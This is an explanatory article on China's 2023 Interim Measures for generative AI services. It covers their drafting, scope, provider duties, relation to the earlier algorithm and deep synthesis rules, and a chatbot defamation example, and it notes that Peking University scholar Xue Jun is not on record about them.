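# Xue Jun on China's 2023 Interim Measures for Generative AI Services

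## Xue Jun and the making of the Interim Measures

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法) are China's rules for services that offer AI-generated text, images, audio, video or similar content to the public on the mainland. Seven government agencies, led by the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), published them on 13 July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. In *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, the legal researchers Sun and Zeng call them the country's first binding regulation on generative AI. Most of the duties fall on providers, the people and organisations that offer such services, and several build on earlier rules for recommendation algorithms and synthetic media.

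Xue Jun (薛军) is a professor at Peking University Law School who works on civil law and online platform law. English-language readers may confuse him with Xue Lan (薛澜) of Tsinghua University. His field is related to the subject of the Measures, but searches in Chinese and English found no text in which he discusses them. His views on regulation are on record only for a related subject, the rules that online marketplaces write for their merchants.

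### Career and work on platform law

Xue received his first law degree from the Zhongnan University of Politics and Law in 1996, worked for a year at the intermediate court of Nantong, in Jiangsu province, and completed a master's degree in 2000. He then went to Italy, where he was a visiting scholar at Pisa in 2001 and received a doctorate in law in Rome in 2005. He has worked at Peking University since July 2005. These dates come from Peking University Law School's *Professor Xue Jun,Civil and Commercial Law* (2014), which lists his fields as civil, commercial, comparative and Roman law. The school's *电子商务法专业方向* (2024), a brochure for master's students specialising in e-commerce law, includes that subject among his fields and lists him as vice-dean of the school and director of the university's Research Center of E-commerce Law.

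Xue's biographies disagree about where he earned his doctorate. The Sino-Italian Center On Administration of Justice's *XUE Jun* gives the University of Rome La Sapienza, while the law school and Peking University's *Jun Xue* give Tor Vergata, also in Rome. His employer is more likely to be right. The Sino-Italian centre, of which Xue is honorary director, also lists him as an expert adviser on legislation to the Finance and Economics Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. He therefore has some inside experience of lawmaking, but nothing in these biographies connects him with the drafting of the Interim Measures.

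The e-commerce centre began in September 2013 as a research base that brought together government, business and universities, and it became a university research centre in 2018. According to the law school, it cooperates extensively with government departments and internet companies, and its students can help with legislative and policy proposals. Its ties to both regulators and the kind of company they regulate are relevant context for any comment by its director.

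The fullest first-hand source for Xue's thinking is *The online business platform as rule maker and rule enforcer*, a set of English slides on the website of UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on international trade law. The slides are undated but describe a regulation that took effect on 1 February 2026. They deal with the double role of an online marketplace, which writes the rules for its merchants and punishes those who break them.

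China's E-Commerce Law, in force since January 2019, limits that power, and Xue identifies five limits. A platform's rules must be open, fair and just. The operator must publish them so that the people affected can know their content, and it must hear public opinion before changing them. A merchant who rejects a change must be free to leave. Finally, the rules may not infringe the legitimate rights of merchants, consumers or others. Xue adds that well-established law already protects consumers, so the merchants' position attracts more attention.

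He thinks this has had mixed results. He considers the requirement that operators publish their rules fully met, though some practical problems remain. But he says consultation has become a "mere formality", and operators change their rules often and as they please. Under pressure from competitors, they also sacrifice too much of merchants' interests to please shoppers. Xue's example is the "only refund" rule, which lets buyers get their money back without returning the goods. When operators fine or restrict a merchant, they often fail to explain the facts behind the decision, and the merchant's right to appeal is weak. Some operators have also used their rules to interfere with merchants' freedom to set prices.

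The regulation of February 2026, which the CAC issued jointly with the State Administration for Market Regulation, answers several of these complaints:

- Before changing its rules, an operator must ask for opinions in a conspicuous place on its homepage. It must give reasons for the opinions it does not adopt and keep the file for at least three years.
- An operator that penalises a merchant must state the facts and the grounds. If software alone has handled the merchant's complaint, the merchant can demand a decision by a person.
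- An operator may not force merchants to refund buyers without a return of the goods, or use its pricing rules to make them sell below cost.

Xue also points to gentler instruments in the same regulation, which he calls "soft law". They include regular consultation with the affected parties, annual compliance reports and outside assessments. In his conclusion, he expects the rules that platforms write and enforce to become the main "living law" of international trade. He also sees public and private law converging here, since a Chinese court reviewing a platform's rule may take competition law and public policy into account.

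Xue thus puts much weight on whether the people under a rule can find it, comment on it, contest its use against them and leave. This is a considered position on marketplaces, but applying it to generative AI would be guesswork, because the provider's relation to its users is different and the state's main worry is the content that a model produces. The slides do not discuss generative AI. Their one mention of AI, in the provision on complaints, comes from the regulation that Xue quotes.

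### His comments on the Measures

Nine searches found no article, interview or press quotation in which Xue comments on the April draft or the final Measures, and no second-hand report of such a comment. The searches did not reach the pages where the CAC posts expert commentaries on its own rules, so a text by him may exist there. Until one is found, his opinion of the Measures is unknown, and it cannot be inferred from the opinions of other Chinese scholars.

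Sun and Zeng (2023), in *Unveiling China’s Generative AI Regulation*, report that seven Chinese scholars objected during the consultation to a draft clause requiring every generative AI service to undergo a security assessment, an official review of its risks and safeguards. The scholars wanted to limit the assessment to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and the final text does so. Sun and Zeng do not name the scholars, so their account does not show whether Xue was one of them.

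The best source for the content of the Measures is the official Chinese text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023). Law firms and academics have written interpretations of it under their own names.

### From draft to rule

The CAC has managed online content for the Chinese state since 2014. Kawashima (川島) (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, a Japanese study of how China weighs regulation against innovation, describes the CAC as the government side of the Communist Party's propaganda apparatus and says its main task is to manage public opinion online. By the end of 2022 it had written rules for online content, recommendation algorithms and "deep synthesis", the use of software to generate or alter media. It adopted the deep synthesis rules in November 2022, the same month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Kawashima thinks that the new chatbots immediately opened a gap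 in what those rules could cover, and that the CAC set out to fill it.

Kawashima doubts that the draft was rushed, although it came out only weeks after OpenAI's GPT-4. It already dealt in some detail with how developers train models and with the people who label training data. Kawashima is inferring this from the wording, without drafting papers, but the inference is consistent with the regulator's record of writing rules for algorithms for some time before the draft.

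The public stages of the process were these:

- **11 April 2023.** The CAC released the draft for comment. Han Kun (2023), a Chinese law firm, counted 21 articles and gave 10 May as the deadline for comments.
- **23 May.** A CAC executive meeting approved the Measures.
- **10 July.** The date on the order, which bears the names of the heads of all seven agencies.
- **13 July.** The agencies published the text.
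- **15 August.** The Measures took effect.

Some accounts, Kawashima's among them, treat 10 July as the date of publication because the order bears that date.

The CAC approved the measures only thirteen days after comments closed, but the order is dated almost seven weeks later. The order records that the six other agencies consented, but not when they did so or whether anyone changed the text during those weeks.

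Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), in *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released*, list the six agencies that issued the Measures with the CAC. Four are the ministries of public security (which runs the police), education, science and technology, and industry and information technology. The other two are the National Development and Reform Commission, which is the state's economic planner, and the National Radio and Television Administration, which regulates broadcasting. Article 16 also gives a supervisory role to the press and publication authorities, although they did not issue the Measures.

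The CAC issued the April draft alone. While it was still considering the comments, Sun and Zeng pointed out that promoting AI was the responsibility of other bodies, especially the science and industry ministries, and predicted that competition and coordination among the agencies would affect the regulation of generative AI. Both ministries then joined the CAC in issuing the final text, which Kawashima describes as an abrupt turn towards innovation. The ministries may have brought about that turn, but companies and lawyers had also criticised the draft in public, and the order does not identify who asked for which change.

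### Legal rank and structure

The Measures are a departmental rule (部门规章), legislation that ministries and other central government agencies make within their own fields. Under China's Legislation Law, departmental rules rank below the administrative regulations of the State Council, the central government's cabinet, which in turn rank below statutes passed by the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee. A departmental rule must implement something in a statute or administrative regulation, and the higher law prevails if they conflict. When a subject falls under several agencies, they can issue a rule jointly, as the seven agencies did here. The 2026 platform regulation that Xue discusses has the same rank, and he calls it a "departmental regulation" in his slides.

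The International Bar Association's *China's regulation of artificial intelligence* accordingly lists the Measures under regulations and not under laws, and notes that China has no statute aimed directly at AI. The Measures borrow their authority from more general statutes. Article 1 cites four:

- the Cybersecurity Law
- the Data Security Law
- the Personal Information Protection Law
- the Science and Technology Progress Law, which concerns the promotion of research and innovation.

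The April draft had cited only the first three.

This dependence matters most when a provider breaks the rules. Under Article 21, the authorities punish a breach according to the four statutes and other higher law. They use the penalties in the Measures, which don't include fines, only where higher law has none. They can then warn the provider, criticize it publicly and order it to correct the breach by a deadline. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service.

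Cai's (2023) side-by-side comparison, *新法速递 |《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿*, shows that the word "interim" (暂行) was added to the title after the April draft. The Measures neither explain the word nor set an expiry date. The government most likely added it because it expected a statute to follow. *China* (2023), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, points to the State Council's legislative plan of 31 May 2023, which included preparing a draft AI law. Such a law would outrank the Measures and could replace them.

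That law has been slow to come, and the interim rule has now lasted more than three years. A research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law on 15 August 2023, the day the Measures took effect, and other scholars' drafts followed in 2024. In October 2026 institutes at Zhejiang University released another, according to Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026). Scholars interviewed by the magazine said the Zhejiang draft responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms.

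The final text has 24 articles in five chapters. Chapter I (Articles 1 to 4) sets out the purpose, the scope, the principle that development and security carry equal weight, and general standards for content and conduct. Chapter II (5 to 8) provides for state encouragement of the technology and sets requirements for training data and its labelling. Chapter III (9 to 15) covers how services are run, from user agreements and privacy to the removal of illegal content. Chapter IV (16 to 21) covers supervision, security assessment, the filing of algorithms with the CAC, and penalties. Chapter V (22 to 24) defines the main terms, covers licences and foreign investment, and gives the date the measures take effect.

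## Which activities are covered, and how development is weighed against security

Article 2 defines which activities the Measures cover, and Article 3 sets out how the state should supervise them. Xue is not on record about either article. Law firms and other scholars have argued for keeping research and in-house use outside the Measures, and they disagree about whether the Measures are strict or lenient.

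### What Article 2 covers

In the official text, the first paragraph of Article 2 limits the Measures to services that generate content for the public in mainland China. Article 22 defines generative AI technology broadly, as models and related technologies that can generate text, images, audio, video or other content. The April draft also listed code. The final text does not, but its list is open-ended and code is a kind of text, so a coding assistant open to the public is very probably still covered.

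The Measures apply wherever the provider is based. China cannot easily punish a company abroad, so under Article 20 the CAC must have other bodies take "technical measures" against foreign services that break the rules, which in practice means blocking them. It is harder to decide whether the Measures cover a foreign provider that tries to keep Chinese users out. Sun and Zeng note that ChatGPT did not accept registrations from China, yet soon after its release logins were on sale on the shopping site Taobao. They think the Measures cover a service as long as the public in China can reach it. The provider could argue that it is not providing anything to people it has turned away, and Article 2 does not settle the point.

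Under the second paragraph, where the state has separate rules for using generative AI services in news publishing, film and television production, or literary and artistic work, those rules apply. The paragraph gives them precedence but does not exempt these fields.

The third paragraph excludes industry associations, companies, educational and research institutions, public cultural institutions and similar bodies that develop or use the technology without offering a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. The exclusion depends on what an organisation does with its model, so a university that opens a chatbot to the public has the same duties as a company that does so.

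Neither Article 2 nor the definitions in Article 22 explain who "the public" is.

### What changed from the April draft

The draft applied to those who "research, develop or use" generative AI products to serve the public in mainland China. One widely circulated English translation treated the activity and serving the public as alternative conditions, so that research alone would have been enough. In their article on the draft, Sun and Zeng call that translation misleading because both conditions had to be met. The Chinese sentence supports them. On their reading, the draft never covered a laboratory that did not serve the public, and the new third paragraph clarified the law more than it changed it.

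Kawashima nevertheless describes the draft as covering everything from development to the finished service. The two accounts are compatible, because the draft's duties on training data applied to development, but only for organisations that went on to serve the public. This is still true of the final text, in which Articles 7 and 8 regulate how providers train models and label data. Those duties cover training done before the service launches.

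Duan and colleagues welcome the exclusion because compliance is a heavy burden at the research stage, and because many companies were worried about the legal risk of using generative AI to make their own staff more efficient. They conclude that the exclusion encourages innovation and fits a cautious but tolerant style of supervision. Sun and Zeng's work suggests another reason. The draft treated every generative AI service as able to shape public opinion or mobilise people, and Sun and Zeng infer that the CAC was putting the interests of society ahead of individual interests such as privacy. A model that the public cannot reach poses little danger of shaping opinion or mobilising people.

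The text supports the first two reasons well. Without the exclusion, a research group might have to write labelling rules, train its annotators and check samples of their work for a model it never meant to release. The exclusion also refers to companies and to the use of the technology, so it clearly applies to in-house tools.

The third reason explains less, because Article 1 also gives the protection of individuals' and organisations' rights as a purpose, and Article 4 prohibits discrimination and harm to people's health. An employer that uses a model to assess its staff could discriminate against them or harm their health without involving the public. The Measures leave such cases to other law, including the Personal Information Protection Law. According to Sun and Zeng, the rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis also apply regardless of who receives the service, so an organisation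 outside the Measures may still have duties.

### Four cases at the boundary

A language model that a university trains for use only by its own researchers falls outside the Measures, however capable it is. If the university later opens the model to the public, it becomes a provider, and the authorities can ask it to explain where its training data came from. The Measures do not specify how a provider should handle data it collected while exempt. It is also unclear how they apply if the university shares the model with a few other institutions. Sun and Zeng raised almost the same problem about the draft, and the final text only partly resolves it.

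An assistant that a company builds for its own employees is also outside the Measures. The exemption covers the company using the tool, but not necessarily its supplier. If the company has bought accounts on a public chatbot, the chatbot's operator is still a provider. The text sets no limit on the size of a closed group and does not specify whether contractors, franchisees or paying members count as insiders. A company that gives its customers access would find it difficult to call the tool internal.

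In the third case, a developer sells access to its model through a programming interface, and a business customer uses the interface to run a public chatbot. The customer is clearly a provider, even if it has trained nothing itself. It is less clear whether the developer is also a provider. Article 22's definition of providers includes those who offer generative AI services through an interface, but Article 2 defines such a service as one offered to the public, and this developer may have only one business customer.

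The April draft was clearer because it defined a provider to include anyone who used an interface to help others generate content themselves. Han Kun's comparison of the two versions shows that the final one omits those words. Sun and Zeng also mention an expert opinion on the CAC's WeChat account that supports "vertical supply" of the technology among the organisations listed in Article 2. That opinion may help a developer that sells only to other companies, but it is not law, and Sun and Zeng do not name its author. A developer whose interface is open to anyone who signs up is very likely a provider. The Measures can be read either way for a developer with a single corporate client, so the cautious course is to assume that they apply.

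If both companies are providers, the Measures do not divide the duties between them. The chatbot company may be both a provider and a user, since Article 22 defines users as organisations or individuals that use a service to generate content. Sun and Zeng expected the draft to encourage companies at the end of the supply chain to pass risk back to developers by contract. They warned that the outcome would depend on each side's resources and what each knew about the model.

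The last case is a laboratory that publishes a model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training and that others need to run it. Sun and Zeng asked in 2023 whether the draft covered a model that anyone could download and install. The final text does not address this. The better argument is that publishing a file is not a service that generates content, and that Article 22 distinguishes the technology from the service. But the laboratory has offered the public the means to generate content, and a regulator worried about public opinion may not care who runs the model.

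Anyone who downloads an open model's weights and runs a public chatbot on them is a provider. That provider must use a foundation model from a lawful source and explain the training data if an inspector asks. This could be difficult because, as Sun and Zeng point out, many open models come without full details of their training data and have passed through a chain of contributors who each modified them.

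### What Article 3 requires

For services within scope, Article 3 commits the state to giving development and security equal weight and to combining the promotion of innovation with governance by law. Under the same article, supervision should be "inclusive and prudent" (包容审慎), which Duan and colleagues understand as tolerance towards services that are not yet mature. It should also vary by category and grade (分类分级), meaning that regulators should treat different kinds of service and different levels of risk differently.

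The article speaks only of what the state will do. It places no duty on providers, and it gives no rule for deciding a case in which development and security conflict. Its effect therefore depends on other provisions:

- For development, Articles 5 and 6 encourage new applications, home-grown algorithms and chips, shared computing power and the orderly opening of public data.
- For security, Article 4 sets limits on content, Article 19 gives regulators powers of inspection, and Article 21 allows them to suspend a service.
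- Article 16 tells the competent agencies to find methods of supervision that suit innovation, and to write the rules or guidelines for each category and grade.
- Article 17 requires a security assessment and algorithm filing only for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people.

Sun and Zeng list Articles 3, 5 and 6 as pro-business additions to the final text. This slightly overstates what was added, because Article 3 of the draft already supported innovation in basic technology and international cooperation. The final version moved this support to Article 6 and expanded it. The commitment to give development and security equal weight is new.

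The provisions on development have less legal force than those on security. Articles 5 and 6 "encourage", "support" and "promote", but they name no responsible agency, budget or deadline. The security provisions impose duties on providers, who can be penalised for breaching them. Development gains more from the limits on regulation than from this general encouragement, because the exclusion in Article 2 and the narrower scope of Article 17 free particular organisations from particular duties. Article 19 also helps companies by requiring inspectors to keep trade secrets confidential.

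Grading services by risk remained mostly a plan. Article 17 creates the one clear division between services, and Article 16 leaves the rest to later rules. Since then the authorities have mainly regulated by type of application, which is a form of supervision by category but does not sort services by level of risk. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* describes separate measures for labelling AI-generated content, ethics governance and human-like AI services, and says that this approach lets regulators respond faster to new technology.

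### Are the Measures strict or lenient?

Scholars disagree about this partly because they compare the Measures with different things. Kawashima describes an abrupt turn towards innovation relative to the April draft, which had a strong element of control. The two texts support this reading, since the final version explicitly excludes research and in-house use, softens several duties and removes the fines. Jia and Wang (2023) noticed the change at once. In *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, they called the text much more supportive than expected and observed that it came out a day after Premier Li Qiang had publicly backed large technology companies.

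However, the shift toward development did not extend to political content. The draft already banned content that subverted state power or split the country, and the final Article 4 adds content that endangers national security and interests, damages the national image or undermines social stability. But it also gives companies some room for honest error by replacing the draft's ban on "false information" with one on "false and harmful information" and dropping a vague ban on anything that might disturb the economic or social order.

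That list is good evidence for Abiri and Huang's argument in *A Red Flag* (2023) that China has deliberately slowed the development of generative AI, mainly for internal political reasons. They welcome the slowdown because they think it may restrain an international race to the bottom and give other countries time to think about their own rules.

But evidence of political caution does not show that the government wanted to slow the technology down. A government with that aim would be unlikely to promise shared computing power and more public training data in the same document. Sun and Zeng cite a report that eleven companies had filed their algorithms and received approval to serve the public by 4 September 2023, less than three weeks after the Measures took effect, though they add that some may have filed voluntarily. The need for approval may well have delayed some launches, but the delay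 could be a side effect of controlling content rather than the goal. Abiri and Huang's abstract calls the Measures "forthcoming" while also giving the date they took effect, so part of their analysis may have been written about the draft, which it fits better than the final version.

Angela Zhang (2024), then a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Zhang argues that China is lenient for strategic reasons, and that this may give its AI companies a short-term advantage over European and American competitors. Zhang warns that regulation may fall behind the technology until there is an accident, or even a disaster, and therefore calls for more international dialogue with China on safety.

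The exclusion in Article 2 supports this concern, because even a powerful model triggers no duty under the Measures while it stays in the laboratory. Enforcement may also be weak. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the final national standard for the security of generative AI services. In its introduction to the translation, *Cybersecurity Technology*, CSET doubts that the stricter requirements are enforceable when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly. Still, the rules on political speech are not lenient, and a claim about advantage over foreign rivals needs evidence of how each country enforces its rules, which the wording of the Measures doesn't provide.

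Article 14 of the Measures requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. It does not promise immunity to a provider that takes these steps, and Article 9 still makes providers responsible as producers of online content. Some supporters also make the Measures sound more lenient than this. In *财经三人谈* (2023), a group of short comments on the Chinese news site Huanqiu, Li Aijun compares Article 14 to a "safe harbour", a rule that protects a company from liability if it follows certain steps.

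Kawashima's account has the most support, provided that the turn towards innovation refers to how the state treats companies. The state gave developers more freedom to build and test models, but tightly controlled the content those models could provide to the public.

### The planned AI law

A general AI law could change both which activities are covered and how development is weighed against security, but China had still not passed one by late 2026. An early scholars' draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, by a group that included Zhang Linghan and Yang Jianjun, would let developers train models on copyrighted works in most cases. It also sets out when developers, providers and users are liable for misuse. In June 2025, according to the law firm HSF Kramer, representatives from the National People's Congress proposed a law that would support innovation, classify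 risks and clarify duties at each stage of an AI system's life. MLex's *Top China legal adviser calls for advancing AI lawmaking* (2025) reported that Shi Jianzhong, a senior government adviser, called again for legislation in the Communist Party's legal newspaper in December 2025.

The government has moved more slowly than the scholars. *中国人工智能立法* (2026), published in June in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, says that China has committed itself to more research on AI legislation and will move on to drafting. It warns against a law that is driven by anxiety about risk and treats all AI as one thing. In September, Li Shuguang, the dean of Tianjin University's law school, was still asking for faster work on a basic AI law, according to Chen Bin's report *专家学者探讨如何解决AI时代的法治难题* (2026).

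The case for a statute now rests on companies' costs as well as safety. In November, Cao Jingrui's *法治保障如何护航人工智能发展？* (2026) described a Beijing seminar at which Yu Fei of the China University of Political Science and Law argued that scattered rules, inconsistent standards and unclear liability raise those costs. Yu wants systematic legislation that settles basic principles and matches each party's liability to its conduct and its control over the outcome. Caixin reports that the Zhejiang University draft of October, which takes up similar complaints, also contains specific provisions to protect users' rights.

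Xie, Ren and Zhou consider China's current system of departmental rules largely complete in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), a survey for Han Kun. Jia Weiheng and Long Jiwei, commenting on the December 2025 draft rules for human-like AI, write that the draft, like the Interim Measures, covers only services offered to the public in mainland China.

A statute might not keep that limit. Sun and Zeng noted in 2023 that the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' model law did not appear to include it. If the legislature followed that model, laboratory research and in-house tools could be covered for the first time.

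## What providers must do, and how the duties build on earlier rules

Xue has not commented publicly on providers' duties or how they relate to the earlier rules. Most of the duties are in Articles 7 to 19 of the official text. Cai considers them more restrained than those in the April draft, and most are, though a few became heavier.

### Training data and annotation

Article 7 covers both pre-training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data, and the later training that adjusts it. Providers must use data and foundation models (general models that others build on) from lawful sources. They may not infringe intellectual property, and they need consent or another legal basis to use personal information. They must also take "effective measures" to improve the quality of the data and make it more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse.

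The April draft required providers to guarantee those four qualities. Sun and Zeng report that companies and lawyers doubted anyone could do so, because developers train models on open internet text and synthetic data. In their later comparison, Sun and Zeng describe the change as a move from judging outcomes to judging conduct. A provider is no longer in breach merely because its data contains errors, but it must be able to show what it did about them. The draft also required generated content to be "true and accurate", but Article 4 now requires effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable. It also adds a duty to make the service more transparent.

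For annotation, the labelling of examples from which a model learns, Article 8 requires clear rules, training and quality checks.

The Measures contain no numerical test for any of this, but the 2025 national standard on the security of generative AI services, in force since November of that year, supplies some. Under the standard, developers should sample a data source before collecting from it and reject the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful. The standard is only recommended, so departing from it is not in itself an offence, but assessors can use it as a benchmark.

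On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued opinions, in 24 articles, on how courts should handle AI disputes. The opinions make it easier to train models on personal information that is already lawfully public. People's Court Daily explains in *以人为本智能向善* (2026) that such training is generally not an infringement if the use stays within a reasonable scope and the person has not expressly refused. A use that greatly affects the person's interests still requires consent. To decide what is reasonable, courts look at whether the model needs the information, how sensitive it is, and what the person could have expected when making it public.

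The court did not settle whether developers may train on copyrighted works without permission. *技术不是“免责牌”* (2026), a second article in the court's newspaper, says the drafters left the question open because there was still too little practice to support a consensus. Providers therefore don't know exactly what their Article 7 duty to respect copyright forbids.

### Content, users and personal data

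Article 9 makes the provider responsible as a "producer of online information content" (网络信息内容生产者). The draft used a new, undefined term, "generated content producer". The final wording comes from rules on online content that the CAC issued in 2019. Zhong Lun (2024), a Chinese law firm, explains that under those rules producers may not make or publish illegal content, such as material that endangers national security. They must also take steps against merely undesirable content, such as vulgar material.

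Article 9 adds online information security duties, which Sun and Zeng trace to the Cybersecurity Law. A provider has to read that law and the 2019 rules alongside the Measures and its own user agreements to learn the full extent of its responsibility.

Those agreements are a new requirement. The provider must sign one with each registered user, setting out both sides' rights and obligations. Sun and Zeng point out that the provider cannot use the agreement to pass all its liability to the user, because the same article that requires the agreement also makes the provider responsible as a producer.

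Under Article 10, providers must publish whom their service is for and what it is meant to do, and help users understand the technology. They must also guard against minors becoming too dependent on it; the draft had protected users of all ages.

Article 11 requires providers to protect what users type. They may not collect unnecessary personal information or unlawfully keep or share inputs that identify a user. They must also deal promptly with requests to see, correct or delete personal information.

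The draft banned providers from profiling users based on their inputs and habits. The final text drops that ban, and Sun and Zeng infer that providers now have more freedom to profile. The Personal Information Protection Law still limits that freedom. The final text also drops the draft's requirement to verify users' real identities, but this changes little because the deep synthesis rules contain a similar requirement.

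### Labelling, illegal content and complaints

Article 12 requires providers to label images, video and other generated content under the deep synthesis rules. Those rules require a technical mark in all generated content, and a conspicuous label where the public might be misled, for example by a chatbot that writes like a person.

Separate labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, define the labelling duty more exactly. They distinguish labels that people can see or hear from labels hidden in a file's metadata, which identify the provider. Online platforms must check the metadata of what their users post and warn viewers about generated content. This is the main change, because the Interim Measures made only providers responsible for labelling. A provider may leave off the visible label at a user's request, but only if their agreement makes the user responsible for labelling and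 the provider keeps a record for at least six months.

Article 14 requires providers to stop, correct and report illegal content, but it drops the draft's three-month deadline for preventing the same content from appearing again. Sun and Zeng treat this as a relaxation, and it is one, but providers must still correct the model, and the duty to report is new. When a user breaks the law with the service, the provider can now respond in steps, from a warning to closing the account, where the draft provided only for suspending or ending the service. The provider must also keep records of these cases and report them.

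Providers must also offer an easy way to complain, publish their procedure and time limits for handling complaints, and tell people the result (Article 15). Users can also complain directly to the authorities (Article 18).

### Security assessment, filing and penalties

The recommendation algorithm rules set the filing procedure for services that need a security assessment and algorithm filing under Article 17. Within ten working days of starting a service, the company must submit details such as the type of algorithm, its field of use and a self-assessment report. It must also report later changes and cancel the filing when the service closes.

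In practice the CAC has added a more demanding filing for the generative AI service itself, which a company completes before launch. By the end of 2024 it had accepted 302 services. An application that only calls a model already on file can usually register with the CAC's local branch instead. Under the 2025 standard, at least 90% of the model's sampled answers to test questions in the assessment should be acceptable.

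Under Article 19, inspectors can require a provider to explain the source, scale and type of its training data, its annotation rules and how its algorithm works, and to give "necessary" technical and data support. An inspector might rely on the support requirement to demand some of the data, but it does not create a general duty to surrender all of it. Sun and Zeng read the article more broadly, saying that the provider must hand over the actual data and algorithms.

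If a provider refused to correct a breach or the case was serious, the draft let the authorities fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan and end the service. The final text has neither penalty. Providers can still face much larger fines under the statutes that Article 21 applies first. The Personal Information Protection Law, for instance, allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. Serious misconduct can also lead to police penalties or prosecution. Dropping the draft's fines therefore matters mainly for breaches that no higher law punishes, perhaps including badly written annotation rules.

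### The three sets of rules compared

| | Recommendation algorithm rules | Deep synthesis rules | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | March 2022 | January 2023 | August 2023 |
| What they regulate | Algorithms that generate, push, rank, filter or make dispatch decisions in online services | Technology that generates or alters text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes | Services that offer generated content to the public |
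| Whom they bind | Service providers | Providers, technical supporters and users | Mainly providers; users have some duties |
| Main additions | Algorithm filing, a way to switch off personal recommendations, limits on unfair pricing | Labels, identity checks, consent for editing faces and voices | Detailed duties on training data, foundation models and annotation |

A public chatbot can fall under all three. Chambers' *Navigating the Legal Requirements of Generative Artificial Intelligence in China* notes that the recommendation algorithm rules, despite their name, cover algorithms that generate content. The drafters could therefore reuse the filing system unchanged.

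Chambers' *A Quick Glance at China’s First Regulatory Endeavour on Generative AI* concludes that the Measures add no substantial new obligations to the two earlier sets of rules, and mostly apply existing requirements to generative AI. That is fair for labelling, filing and complaints, but it understates the change for developers. The deep synthesis rules already required companies to manage their training data, but did not address annotation or the origin of foundation models.

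Unlike the Measures, the deep synthesis rules also have a category for the "technical supporter" (技术支持者), an organisation or person that provides technical support for a deep synthesis service. A company that supplies a model to a chatbot operator fits this description even if it never deals with the public. Technical supporters must manage their training data securely and review their algorithms regularly. Those that support a service that can shape public opinion must also file their algorithms.

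The Measures leave it unclear whether a supplier with a single business customer is a provider. A supplier that is not a provider is still regulated, but it escapes some of the heavier duties, because the deep synthesis rules make the service provider responsible for handling user complaints and adding visible labels.

### An example: a chatbot that defames someone

Suppose company A runs a public chatbot on a model it accesses through company B's API. A user asks about a local accountant, and the chatbot falsely says she was convicted of fraud. The accountant finds out and complains to A.

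Company A is a provider, so under Article 4 it must respect her reputation and take effective measures to make the chatbot accurate. Under Article 15, A must deal with her complaint promptly and tell her the result. The complaint also means that A has discovered the content. If the statement is illegal content, Article 14 requires A to stop the chatbot from repeating it, correct the cause and report to the authorities. The article does not define illegal content, but Sun and Zeng think it probably means content that other laws prohibit, and a false accusation of crime very likely qualifies.

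A can block answers about her but cannot retrain B's model, so it needs a contract that obliges B to help. If B also counts as a provider, it has the same duties as A. Otherwise, it has the duties of a technical supporter, which concern its data and algorithms more than any particular answer. The user did nothing wrong by asking, but could be liable for spreading the accusation, especially after learning that it was false.

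If A ignores the complaint, the authorities can penalise it under Article 21, but the penalty does not compensate the accountant. To get compensation, she must sue under the Civil Code. A breach of the Measures may help her prove fault, but it does not decide the case.

The Supreme People's Court's opinions made her position clearer. Under Article 3, liability depends on fault unless a statute provides otherwise. In *规则转译* (2026), Sun Haoliang, a vice-president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, lists factors courts should weigh, including how autonomous and transparent the system is, how much harm it could do and whether prevention was technically possible. The opinions instead apply product liability to self-driving cars and other physical AI products.

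The opinions also adapt the Civil Code's "notice and takedown" rule, which courts developed for websites that host other people's content. If the accountant notifies A and A fails to act promptly, for example by stopping the false answer, A is liable for the resulting harm. She can also ask the court for an injunction before suing. A cannot defend itself by saying that an AI wrote the answer, according to Fang Jianzhong of Hangzhou Dianzi University in *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”* (2026). Fang adds that the liability of developers, operators and users depends on each one's fault and technical control, so B might share the liability if the error came from its model and B could have prevented it.

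A's liability for the period before the accountant complained is less certain. Chinese courts have decided at least two well-known cases on "AI hallucination", in which a model makes something up. The provider in the first case was not liable, but the provider in the second was, after its model invented a criminal charge. The second outcome is encouraging for the accountant, though under a fault rule much depends on what A had done to prevent such errors. Fang thinks the standard of fault is among the parts of the opinions that courts will still find hard to apply.

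Even if the accountant wins, she may not receive much. In an article on damages, *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿*, Xu Wei (2025) of Shanghai University of Political Science and Law argues that awards should be low because the provider is usually only negligent and few people see any one answer. Xu would exclude harm that arises later from the false content, and would not usually award damages for distress. Instead of apologising, the provider could send a correction to the users who saw the statement. This would suit the accountant if one person read the answer and did nothing, but it would be much less adequate if that person was her largest client.

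### Content producer or intermediary?

Article 9 classifies the provider as a producer, but the court applies a rule designed for intermediaries. A producer is responsible for what it publishes, while an intermediary that hosts other people's material is generally liable only if it knew or should have known of the infringement, or failed to act after a notice. Scholars had argued for years about which approach to apply before the opinions appeared.

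Chatbots fit neither description well. No third party uploads a chatbot's answers, so only the provider could be called their author. But Sun and Zeng observe that the provider is less directly connected to the content than an ordinary producer, because users supply the prompts. Zhong Lun says a service like ChatGPT has both roles and needs safeguards for each.

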